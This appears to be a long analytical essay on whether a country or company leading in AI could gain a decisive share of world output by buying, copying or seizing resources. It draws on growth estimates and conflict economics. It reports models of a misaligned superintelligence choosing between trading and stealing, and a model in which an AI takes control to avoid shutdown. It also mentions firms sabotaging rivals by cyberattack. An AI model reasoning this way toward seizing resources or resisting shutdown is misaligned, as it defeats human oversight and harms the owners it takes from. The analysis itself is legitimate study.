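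Forethought's article uses Britain to show that one country might still get past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The American share is 25%, and eight times that would be an impossible 200%, so Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same multiplication takes China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, which would give it two-thirds.

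This is a loose analogy. Britain finished at 8%, so its history doesn't show an economy passing half, and its rise took four centuries and came with an empire. But the United States would need only a threefold rise in the ratio to reach half, and China a fourfold rise, rather than an eightfold one.

A group of countries could also cross the threshold together. Davidson counts the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the group would fall below half if any member left. Including South Korea and Taiwan, which the list omits, would add some margin.

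### Objections from dependence, copying and precedent

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson grants that this would be expensive but doesn't think it defeats the argument. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Recovering from a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 48 years at today's pace, 19 months if output doubles every year, and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. He thinks gradual separation is more likely, with the leader growing a little more slowly for a while.

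The example depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former output while everyone else fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would be level. The leader would lose lithography machines and memory, while the others would lose the best AI, and nobody knows which loss would be worse.

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to others, much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century when they grew faster than the United States. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model that is for sale, and take robots and chips apart.

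The leader's own companies would be responsible for much of AI's spread to other countries. American AI would be worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American companies would therefore compete to tell workers in German factories how to build robots. The German government could tax the output, and the robots would then build more robots in Germany. The American seller would be paid for its service, but nobody would pay the United States for what other German firms learned from the robots. To keep its lead, the American government would have to block sales that make both parties richer, or find a way to charge for what foreign firms learn.

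Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power in a coup and using obedient AI to run the government. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In either case, the leader would not quite be relying on buying alone, because it would buy what it needed from foreigners while its government forbade its own companies to sell to them.

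Washington took some steps in this direction in 2026. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, by Leicht, describes how Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to American organisations, and how the government intervened when the company wanted to widen access. The government later used export controls to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 for a time. Concerns about cyberattacks and scarce compute explain these decisions better than any plan to outgrow Europe. Leicht estimates that a handful of American firms had gained a two-month head start by late May. If output doubled every year, a two-month lead would mean 12% more output, so delays of that length matter little unless growth is far faster or the lead helps those firms pull further ahead.

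An alliance that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent that its members may fear. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of world output trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might never form the alliance. Davidson finds the objection interesting but weak, mainly because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together and a national government can stop part of its own economy from splitting off. An alliance might also use AI to make promises its members can't break, or its members might accept the risk, as the leaders of coups do.

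### Unclaimed resources and nuclear weapons

Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, since growth must stop when technology reaches its limits, and others can then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, where far more energy is available, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when space became accessible might claim 90% of the resources there and keep its share permanently. A country with 60% might claim nearly all of them if an early start helped enough, but Davidson leaves open how much it would help. Claiming unowned resources is neither buying nor seizing them, although countries that had expected a share might see it as little different from seizure.

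Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, questioned whether economic dominance would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also have a huge technological lead and could probably find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces at some point. Even if so, disabling them would hardly be peaceful. Until it found a way, the leading country could not take what a nuclear power refused to sell, however rich it was.

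### A single company

The scenario for a company depends more directly on buying compute. In Forethought's article, a company automates AI research before its competitors and rapidly improves its algorithms. It then buys the vast majority of AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because it can earn more from each chip. Its competitors are left without the chips to catch up. The company spends the following months or years lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making the government dependent on its services. Davidson mentions that it might instead protect its lead by sabotaging its competitors, for example with cyberattacks.

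With most of the compute and the best algorithms, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work, since AI would by then do far more of it than people do. But Davidson thinks that to produce more than half of the world's output, the company would also need more physical capital (such as machines, factories and buildings) than everyone else combined. He estimates the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output of about $100 trillion.

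Nobody can buy that much, since at $1 trillion a year it would take 400 years, even if the owners were willing to sell and prices never rose. The company would instead have to buy a small amount of capital that can make more of itself, such as robots that build robots and the factories they work in. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of this capital and then has nine months before another company catches up in AI. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world owns. If it doubles once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, it reaches about $1.7 trillion.

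The starting sum is more plausible than the growth. Four technology companies planned to spend nearly three-quarters of that sum in 2026, though mostly on data centres, which can't build copies of themselves. Buying up the compute would be harder than Davidson's brief account suggests, because much of it is under long contracts.

The deadline matters because the others would still own far more factories when they caught up in AI. They would produce more machines, learn more from producing them and soon have better ones, so their capital would be larger and grow faster. Davidson later realized that this reasoning treats practice in production as the only way to improve machines. A company with much more intelligent AI might learn more from each machine it builds.

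He therefore added a note saying that the scenario was more plausible than he had thought. He now believed he should consider the AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software using existing chips. The company could experiment with robots throughout the explosion. It would need monthly doublings only at the end, when software progress slows and others can catch up.

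In the discussion of his article, Davidson sketched what he then considered the most plausible version: a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and doublings that take a month at first and then get faster. Six monthly doublings would bring the company to only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion, it would need an average doubling time of about 17 days. Another participant calculated that a slower start could also work. A company starting from $1 trillion could begin with doublings of 2.4 months if the pace doubled after every three doublings, because nine doublings would then take about nine months. Davidson still said he would bet against the company on economic grounds. He also expects its government to have strong reasons to intervene, because so much industry could soon produce many weapons.

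### How fast physical capital could double

Davidson's one-year estimate comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar in 2025. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but they argued that robots able to build robots could double in number in about a year. They thought the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks or days with machines that build at a very small physical scale.

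Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting figure by a different method. He starts with American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each holds. He uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and every product went into making more machines. If $1 of factories and robots can produce 59 cents' worth of new ones in a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new ones start work at once, the stock doubles in 1.2 years.

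The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives 1.2 years if factories run as they would in wartime and nine months if they never stop. Both figures allow for construction delays and costlier mining and energy, and assume no new technology beyond what it takes to replace human workers. If people consume a good part of the output, the figures rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

The table applies these figures to Davidson's company. It starts with $1 trillion and, generously, the rest of the world stays at $400 trillion.

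| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Davidson's requirement) | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 9 months (Binder, factories never stop) | $2 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 1 year (Davidson's estimate just after AGI) | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 2.2 years (Binder, with consumption) | $1.3 trillion | 19 years |

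Today's economy couldn't start at these speeds. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little of the machinery and metal that growth requires. Machinery is about 1% of American output and would have to rise to 17%. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Robots start from an even smaller base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At $30,000 each, the price Binder assumes for mass production, they would be worth less than $500 million. Production has been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would take five and a half years to reach $1 trillion a year.

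Chips may be a tighter limit than either. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought cutting-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year with present technology, but would still allow fairly fast growth. An introduction to Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, makes a more general criticism. It grants that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible, but objects that they "say very little about its likelihood." This is fair, because his tables can show how fast machines could reproduce but not whether their owners and governments would let them.

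A country has more time than a company, so slower growth could be enough for it. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. For the United States, that would change the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 4:3, or 57% of world output, which is past Davidson's threshold. But the full advantage appears only once both sides are doubling every year, about six years after the build-out begins on Binder's figures, and the followers could use those years to copy the leader.

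A country with many factories might also overtake the one with the best AI. Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power. In that case, the leader in AI might have to buy its machines from the rival it was trying to outgrow.

### Whether followers could copy fast enough

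Kokotajlo thought Davidson had greatly overstated the importance of copying. Engineers who take products apart and spies who steal designs work at human speed. If the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal pace, its followers' engineers won't become 100 times faster. He also expected leaks to stop, because AI would do the secret work and no human would know enough to leak anything useful. With a lead of several months, he argued, even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

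Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, when the copier starts with more clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different followers. Davidson pictured Germans with powerful AI bought from American or Chinese companies, while Kokotajlo pictured them with human engineers or much weaker AI.

Suppose human engineers need a year to copy a machine. If the leader moves at 100 times the normal pace, it makes 100 years of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy is obsolete when it is finished. If the followers have AI that makes their engineers ten times faster, copying takes about five weeks, and the leader gains ten years of progress. If their AI is as good as the leader's, copying takes about four days, and the leader gains one year. Copying therefore protects the followers only if they can get AI nearly as good as the leader's.

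Davidson accepted much of this. He estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligent. German companies using Chinese AI that was six months behind could well be too slow. But once software progress ran out, they would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could then catch up if industrial growth still had many years to go.

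Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the intelligence explosion, so that the leader would own more than half of the physical capital that mattered by the time others had comparable AI. He put the chance of an extreme version between 5% and 50%. In that version, superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines and builds them within three months, using perhaps thousands of laboratories that the company has paid for.

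At Binder's growth rates, Davidson's argument is stronger than Kokotajlo's. Even if output doubled every year from the start, a six-month lead would make the leader only 41% larger than an otherwise equal rival. Kokotajlo's argument depends on new technology that makes physical capital double in weeks. Binder deliberately leaves new technology out, so his figures can't rule out such fast growth.

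Who gets AI as good as the leader's depends partly on how many companies sell it. If several American companies sell equally good AI, Germans can buy it and use it to copy American machines. Davidson thought that competition between the sellers might even leave the German factory owners with most of the profit. A critic replied that there would be only a few sellers, and that their superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate on price. A company with a monopoly could refuse to let customers use its AI for copying, and would have a strong reason to, since it would own the technology they wanted to copy. So a company with no serious competitor at home might keep its lead more easily than its country could.

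### The bargaining power of bottleneck suppliers

Kokotajlo described how a company could pay for its expansion by selling drugs, software and entertainment. It would spend the cash on raw materials and labour, and use those to build an economy of robots that no longer needed either. Davidson objected that the company would also need the knowledge and machines of existing firms, which might demand a large part of the gains in return. If the company had to give away most of what it created, it would not outgrow the rest of the world.

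Davidson's main example was ASML. Suppose the leader's AI and ASML's engineers could together build a much better lithography machine. Davidson wasn't sure who would get the profits, because ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up instead. If the leader tried to manage without ASML, the runner-up could team up with ASML and partly catch up.

Some invented numbers show what the runner-up is worth to ASML. Suppose the machine is worth 100. The leader could get 40 by developing its own version, which would arrive late, and ASML could get 30 by waiting for the runner-up. Neither will accept less than it can get without the other, so they bargain over the remaining 30. If they split it equally, the leader ends up with 55 and ASML with 45. Now suppose the runner-up is many years behind, so that waiting brings ASML nothing. They then bargain over 60, and an equal split gives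 the leader 70 and ASML 30. ASML has lost a third of its income, although its machines are as good as before.

The leader would also have to deal with TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers it can't quickly replace. Each could hold out for part of the same gain, so together they might leave the leader with less than half. Leicht thinks the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan can rely on this kind of leverage for as long as their products remain essential to frontier AI. Countries without it might offer sites and electricity for data centres, or manufacturing skills of the kind found in Germany and Japan. But he warns that no such leverage is permanent, and that suppliers will probably need frontier AI themselves to defend it. The leader could therefore also threaten to withhold its AI from them.

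Kokotajlo didn't think ASML could hold out. He argued that the leader could buy the company in a hostile takeover, lure away its staff, or offer its suppliers enormous sums to supply the leader instead, and then build the machines itself in under six months. All of these are purchases if the owners and workers are free to refuse, although a takeover would probably need the Dutch government's consent. Davidson doubted that going to the suppliers would save much time, because ASML had built up its capacity from many years of their output, and even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to replicate it.

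Kokotajlo also suggested that the leader could hack ASML and steal its data, or bribe its directors. Stealing the data is seizure. Bribery involves a payment, but the money goes to directors who are supposed to act for the owners, and the owners get nothing for what they lose. A leader that needs these methods to get past ASML has not passed the rest of the world by buying alone. Davidson didn't expect theft to work, because companies like ASML keep important data on machines with no internet connection and much of the rest is in people's heads.

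Davidson considered the strongest reply to be that the leader might prevent anyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage. ASML would then have no runner-up to wait for and would have to take roughly what the leader offered. ASML would still sign a contract and be paid, but refusing would leave it worse off than if the leader had stayed away, because the leader had stopped the other buyer from catching up. That makes the deal a compelled purchase, even if nobody threatened ASML itself.

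## Enforceable property rights and the models of trading and taking

The analysis of bargaining between the leader and ASML assumed that each side keeps what it owns unless it agrees to sell. If the leader can sabotage its competitors and nobody stops it, that assumption has already partly failed. Economists have studied what happens when it fails completely, so that people keep only what they can defend. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force*, a book on the economics of conflict, compares the choice people then face to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent. AI would make the leader more productive, but it might also make it easier for the leader to sabotage its competitors.

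### Producing and fighting without courts or police

In the standard model, two sides each have a stock of resources, meaning their labour, land and capital together. Each side puts part of its stock into production and the rest into force. A contest function then turns the two amounts of force into chances of winning. The usual one is

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m).

G₁ and G₂ are the resources the first and second sides put into force, p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, and m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. If the first side puts in 60 and the second 40, the first has a 60% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 77% chance when m is 3.

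Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, analyze a version in which the winner takes everything that both sides have produced. The results are the same if the two sides avoid a fight and divide the output in proportion to their chances of winning. Each side gives up whatever the resources it puts into force would have produced. The better producer gives up more per unit, so it arms less and ends up with the smaller share. If it produces b times as much from each unit, the other side puts b^(1/(m+1)) times as much into force.

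Suppose a leading country has 100 units of resources and produces 4 from each, while the rest of the world has 300 units and produces 1 from each. With secure property, the leader has 400 and the others have 300. Without it, and with m = 1, the leader puts 58 units of resources into force and the others put in 117. Total output falls from 700 to 350. The leader produces almost half of that but gets only a third, or 117. Both sides are worse off without property rights, and the leader loses much more than the others.

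In this version, the side with more resources doesn't end up with more. If two sides are equally productive but one has 150 units and the other 100, each puts 62.5 into force and they share the output equally. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, explains that the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. The richer side pulls further ahead only if force is decisive enough.

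These results come from simple assumptions, and Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, warns against taking the inverse link between productivity and power literally. Poor peoples of the steppe conquered richer states, but productive countries have often been powerful too. Under other assumptions about production, the more productive side may be stronger, although further gains in productivity still tend to weaken it. Greater resources bring more power if people dislike risk, or if the two sides make goods that are worth more together. The example also assumed that the rest of the world had plenty of resources to fight with. If the leader had 800 units and the others only 100, the others would put everything into force under the same formulas, and the leader would still get two-thirds.

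Skaperdas also cites work by Gonzalez in which a country may reject a better production technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage against its rivals. An AI leader in that situation would have to improve its defences along with its factories.

Two sides can avoid fighting even when property rights aren't enforced. Skaperdas (1992) shows in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* that they can cooperate even in a single encounter, although one may dominate the other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give several reasons to settle. War destroys things, most people dislike staking everything on one event, and the winner may end up with land but nobody to work it. The sides still arm, because weapons improve their bargaining positions.

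With the contest function above, somebody always arms. If one side puts nothing into force, the other can take everything with a single rifle. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers this a crucial flaw and proposes a function that depends on the difference between the two amounts of force:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁))),

where k measures how much a given difference matters. A side that gives up now keeps something, since even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and carrying off all the spoils. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither arms and each expects 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side, that side spends 66 on force. The other side spends nothing and expects to keep only 6.7% of the prize. An owner of compute could be in the second position if a leader wanted the machines four times as much as the owner did.

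Peace without an enforcer may also be fragile. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that it lasts only if extra force brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or some other outcome. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that Hirshleifer's model breaks down at some value of m, the decisiveness of force, above 1. He gets the opposite result when each side is a group whose members would each rather let the others fight. If AI made small advantages in force decisive, Hirshleifer's hierarchy would be the closest these models come to a decisive strategic advantage.

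### Better at producing or better at force

Relative productivity can refer to production or to the use of force. The example with 100 and 300 units assumed that both sides' force was equally effective. None of these papers works out what happens if AI improves both the leader's production and its force, but one can add a term for the effectiveness of force to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model and solve it again. The leader then gets more than half of the output only if its advantage in force exceeds its advantage in production. If AI makes it four times as productive and its force three times as effective, it gets 46% when m is 1.

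In the example, making the leader's force four times as effective raises its share to half, or 175, and reduces the resources it needs for this from 58 units to 44. But with secure property it would have 400, and no weapon could make up the difference, because the two sides never produce more than 400 in total once they arm. A leader with such an economy should prefer property rights for everyone to a free-for-all. It might do better still if its own property were secure and it could take other people's.

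A fight over a single input comes closer to that situation. Suppose a data centre is worth 400 to the leader and 100 to its owner, because the leader is four times as productive. The leader gives up 4 in production for each unit of resources it puts into force, and the owner gives up 1. The leader's higher productivity raises both the data centre's value to it and its lost production by the same factor, so both sides put in the same amount. With m = 1 and equally effective force, each puts in 25 units and has an even chance of winning. The leader expects to win 200 and gives up 100 of production, for a gain of 100. If it instead paid the owner 100 for the data centre, it would gain 300.

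The leader's gain from fighting is 400 times the square of its chance of winning, so fighting is better than paying 100 only if that chance is above 87%. This requires force about 6.5 times as effective as the owner's. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of productivity. It extends the published models and leaves out damage, punishment and lost supplies. Including them would raise the figures in the right-hand column.

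| Leader's productivity (owner = 1) | Effectiveness in force (owner = 1) above which fighting beats paying what the input is worth to the owner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 18.5 |

So a more productive leader needs a greater advantage in force before it would rather fight than pay. This depends on the owner selling the input for what it is worth to the owner. If the owner of the data centre could charge 250, as a bottleneck supplier might, a leader whose force was 1.6 times as effective as the owner's would do better by fighting.

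Enforceability also affects the price when nobody fights. The data centre is worth 100 to its owner, but with equal force the owner expects to gain only 25 from a fight, so it would sell for 26 under threat. The leader would save 74 by compelling the sale, and the price would fall towards a token amount as the leader's force improved.

A company can take almost nothing by force, except through computer intrusion. A government already has an army, so AI that improves weapons affects its choice between buying compute and taking it far more than it affects a company's.

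### A superintelligence that can trade or steal

In the contest models, both sides can fight. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a taker so strong that resistance eventually becomes pointless. Thompson, an economist, is replying to the view that a misaligned superintelligence, one far more capable than people and indifferent to their welfare, would simply take what it wants. In his example, a system that makes paperclips needs zinc, which people own, and he asks what would stop it from stealing the zinc instead of buying it.

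He begins with the case in which people can still punish a theft. They might impose fines, limit the system's electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access, and they also get the zinc back. Stealing without punishment is better for the system than buying, but buying is better than being punished for stealing, so the system buys if it expects punishment. People punish only if they would lose less by punishing than by letting the theft stand. If they would lose 60 by letting it stand and 40 by punishing, the system buys. If they would lose only 10 by letting it stand, they do so, and the system steals.

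In the buy-or-take condition, q was the probability of punishment. Thompson's model derives q from the victims' own costs, so it is either 1 or 0. He accepts that people may rationally tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. A taker could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, since six thefts of 10 take as much from the owners as one theft of 60. Owners who expected this would have a reason to punish the first theft even at a loss, but Thompson's game has only one round.

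He then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory if they expect to lose less there. The game repeats forever. If the system takes everything, it gains S once, but people then move that part of their production away for good, and the system gets a smaller yield, s, in every later period. If it takes only part, it gains T every period and people stay.

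The choice depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain in the next period counts against the same gain now. A gain of T in every period is worth T/(1 − δ) in total. Taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Limited taking is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

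With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the system takes only part if δ is at least 0.67. If s rises to 35 because people can move only a little of their production or keep working after losing everything, δ must be at least 0.92. If s is above 40, δ would have to be above 1, so the system takes everything however patient it is.

The same condition applies when there is a single taker and people can't leave. They have little reason to produce zinc after losing all of it, so the yield again falls to s. In this case, Thompson calls limited taking a tax, though the owners get nothing in return. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler benefits when the people he takes from prosper.

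The strong party never buys, with or without rivals, though it takes less when it is patient. It never buys because of Thompson's assumption that buying is worth less to the system than any other option, even taking what is left after people have fled. The assumption may be wrong where payment leads owners to produce more. Suppose that paying owners 70% of their output's value leads them to build enough new capacity to double output from 100 to 200. The buyer then keeps 60 each period, more than the 40 it could get from limited taking. With s = 10, buying would also beat taking everything at any δ above 0.44.

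Thompson comes close to this point himself when he says that a superintelligence might bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share so that people would produce more. Payment gives people a stronger incentive to produce than either of these. That could matter a great deal for chips, since memory makers and foundries must decide years ahead how much capacity to build.

People can make stealing hardly worth the trouble even in his last case, which seems the worst for owners because the strong party has only one chance to take anything and no stake in what comes later. They decide how much zinc to produce before any can be taken, so they can produce only enough for themselves. The system can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. It pays if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value to it of a completed trade, I is the value of ignoring people, and β is its discount factor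 for the wait between payment and delivery. If the trade is worth 60 and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays when β is at least 0.5.

This is the only case after the one with punishment in which the strong party buys. Thompson describes people as worse off in each successive case, yet his payoffs give them as much when the system pays in advance as they get from ordinary trade. But they might not deliver. In his model, the advance is worth the same to people whether or not they then do the work, which leaves out the effort they save by breaking their promise. Suppose they receive 50, producing the zinc would cost them 20, and the system can take back only 10. They gain 30 by delivering and 40 by defaulting. The threat of harsh punishment would solve this problem, but a system that could punish harshly could also more easily force people to work without an advance.

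The reported offers to finance SK Hynix's production lines suggest that chip suppliers can get money in advance. They don't show that advance funding protects suppliers from a taker, since the customers were responding to a shortage.

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. But the protection he describes is weak, because limited taking leaves people with only what keeps them producing, which may be very little. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient slave-owner would provide food, education and medical care if these increased output over time. Thompson regards this as a protection against gratuitous cruelty, and it is, but the owner of a chip factory who had only this protection would hardly consider the factory still theirs.

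### A company or a state in the superintelligence's place

Thompson's models describe a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and decides as a single mind, whereas companies and states consist of people with scruples, careers and different interests. The models still fit companies and states better than this difference suggests, because he adapted most of them from work on people. The case with rivals resembles an economic theory about residents who choose between local governments, and the case with payment in advance comes from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

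A company that leads in AI belongs in the case with credible punishment. The state runs the courts and has an interest in deterring theft, so the victim doesn't have to bear the burden of punishment alone. This makes punishment more credible than in Thompson's model, where the people who lose the zinc also bear the burden of getting it back. The other cases would apply to a company only if its government stopped enforcing the law against it or became too weak to do so.

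The company's own government is much closer to the single taker, because owners can't move a data centre quickly. But they can choose where to build the next one, so a government that takes too much would lose future investment to other countries. The government's T and s may differ greatly between existing machines and new ones, even within the same company.

A foreign state has to gain control before it can take anything year after year, and that requires a war or a credible threat of one. Thompson's formula doesn't include the cost of either, or any punishment by third countries. Like his zinc owners, those countries would weigh whether punishing the seizure would hurt them more than letting it stand. A country that buys its chips from the captured factory has much more to lose than one that doesn't, so allies may disagree about whether to act.

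Most of these takers can also offer some compensation, an option Thompson's model leaves out. A government that pays half the market price gains less each period than one that pays nothing, but owners may invest more. Adding this option would give the model a range of prices between taking and buying.

### How long the taker expects to stay ahead

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient. A digital system can have backups and no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He warns that making AI systems short-sighted, which some researchers propose to discourage them from seeking power, could make a powerful system more likely to take everything at once.

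Besides lifespan, the discount factor has to reflect the chance that the taker will no longer be strong enough to collect future gains. Suppose a project expects to lead for six months, with the same chance of losing the lead each month, and expects to collect nothing after that. Its chance of keeping the lead through any one month is five in six. If owners can replace what it takes within a month, its δ is about 0.83 even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. That is high enough for the project to limit its taking when s is 10 but not when s is 35. If owners need a year to produce more, its chance of still leading by then is 11%, and it takes everything in both examples. These inferences from Thompson's formula suggest that a leader in a close race would behave quite differently from his immortal superintelligence.

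A lead of a few months also makes it tempting to take something that would extend it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that fighting, unlike a short-run settlement, can change the balance between two sides for years. A side that cares enough about the future may therefore choose war over a settlement that would be better for it today.

Suppose, in Thompson's example, that a project that takes only part has a 10% chance each period of losing its position, while taking everything would make the position permanent, perhaps because no rival would have enough chips to catch up. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, limited taking is now the better choice only if δ is between 0.79 and 0.94. Below that range, the project is too impatient to wait for future output. Above it, the project values the future enough to secure its position now. Patience protects owners only if the project doesn't expect to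 lose its power, or can't prevent the loss by taking more.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) finds a similar effect in a system that people may switch off. The system earns a reward of 1 each period and has a 1% chance of being shut down each period unless it takes control. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying under human control is worth about 50 to the system, and taking control is worth 99 minus whatever it loses by doing so. It therefore takes control unless it would lose more than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 9.2 and taking control at most 9, so the less patient system stays under human control. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, which makes the attempt look better than it would be in practice.

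A government faces the same problem if it believes a rival state will soon overtake it. Elected leaders may also lose office before the damage to investment becomes visible, which lowers their discount factor.

### Whether the leader still needs the owners' work

Limited taking and payment in advance both depend on the strong party having to give up more to get future output without the owners. Thompson defends this with the theory of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people can, but its computing time could be worth far more in interstellar engineering, in which case it would do better to leave the zinc to people.

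Suppose the leader's AI, running on one accelerator, can do in an hour what takes a technician in a chip factory two hours. If the accelerator would otherwise earn $4 in that hour, the leader gains by hiring the technician at any wage below $2 an hour. The theory correctly predicts gains from trade, but it doesn't imply that the technician can live on the wage. If the technician needs $15 an hour to live, the leader would pay that much only if an hour on the accelerator were worth at least $30. Scarce compute therefore supports wages, and a large increase in the supply of chips could lower them.

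Comparative advantage also gives no protection against seizure. It shows what both parties can gain by exchanging things they own, and assumes they will go on owning them. The technician may be worth hiring at $2 an hour but live on land that the leader wants for a power station. The leader could take the land whether or not it hired the technician.

Whether a leader gains more by seizing compute outright than by limited taking depends on how much of the compute's value comes from its owner's continuing work. The owner of a finished data centre may contribute little that the leader's own staff couldn't. If the machines yield 100 in the period when the leader seizes them and 90 in each period afterwards, then s is 90, far above the 40 available from limited taking. By contrast, a taker might get only 10 a period from ASML's workshops if the engineers left.

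The leader's own progress could remove this protection. As its AI learned to do more of the engineers' work, s would rise from 10 towards 40, and the discount factor needed for limited taking would rise from 0.67 at s = 10 to 0.92 at s = 35. Above 40, even a perfectly patient leader would take everything, unless somebody could still punish it or it preferred to pay.

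## Cases of purchase and conquest in history

The models of trading and taking suggest that a strong buyer will turn to force when it can do so with little loss, when nobody protects the owners, or when the buyer no longer needs the owners' work. The most useful historical cases are those in which the same buyer paid at one time and took at another, because much else stayed the same. In each case, it helps to know what the buyer wanted, who was stronger, who could enforce the owners' rights, and why the buyer changed methods.

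### Treaties and battles in North America

The United States acquired land from Native American nations mostly by treaty at first and increasingly by war later. The economists Anderson and McChesney tried to explain this change in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). Both sides lose lives and property in a war, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects who would probably win.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to the nation living on it. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is worth 30 to either side, so the nation would sell for anything above 30 and the settlers would pay up to 70. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 80%, the nation would sell for anything above zero and the settlers would pay no more than 40. The price falls, but a deal still saves the two sides the 40 that a war would cost them, so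 the settlers' superior strength explains bad terms for the nation better than it explains war.

War becomes more likely if the settlers don't have to pay for it. If taxpayers elsewhere bear the settlers' cost of 20, fighting is worth 80 to the settlers, so they will pay only 20 for the land. War also becomes more likely if deals are hard to make, perhaps because nobody knows who has the right to sell. If arranging and policing a deal costs the two sides 25, the deal is worth making when it saves them 40, but not when taxpayers bear the settlers' cost and it saves them only 20.

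*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, applies Anderson and McChesney's model to modern land disputes. It describes their explanation as combining both problems. In their account, Eastern nations farmed land that their neighbours recognised as theirs, which made it easier to buy. Plains nations followed the bison and had more trouble enforcing their claims. A standing army then made fighting cheaper for settlers and created officers whose careers depended on war.

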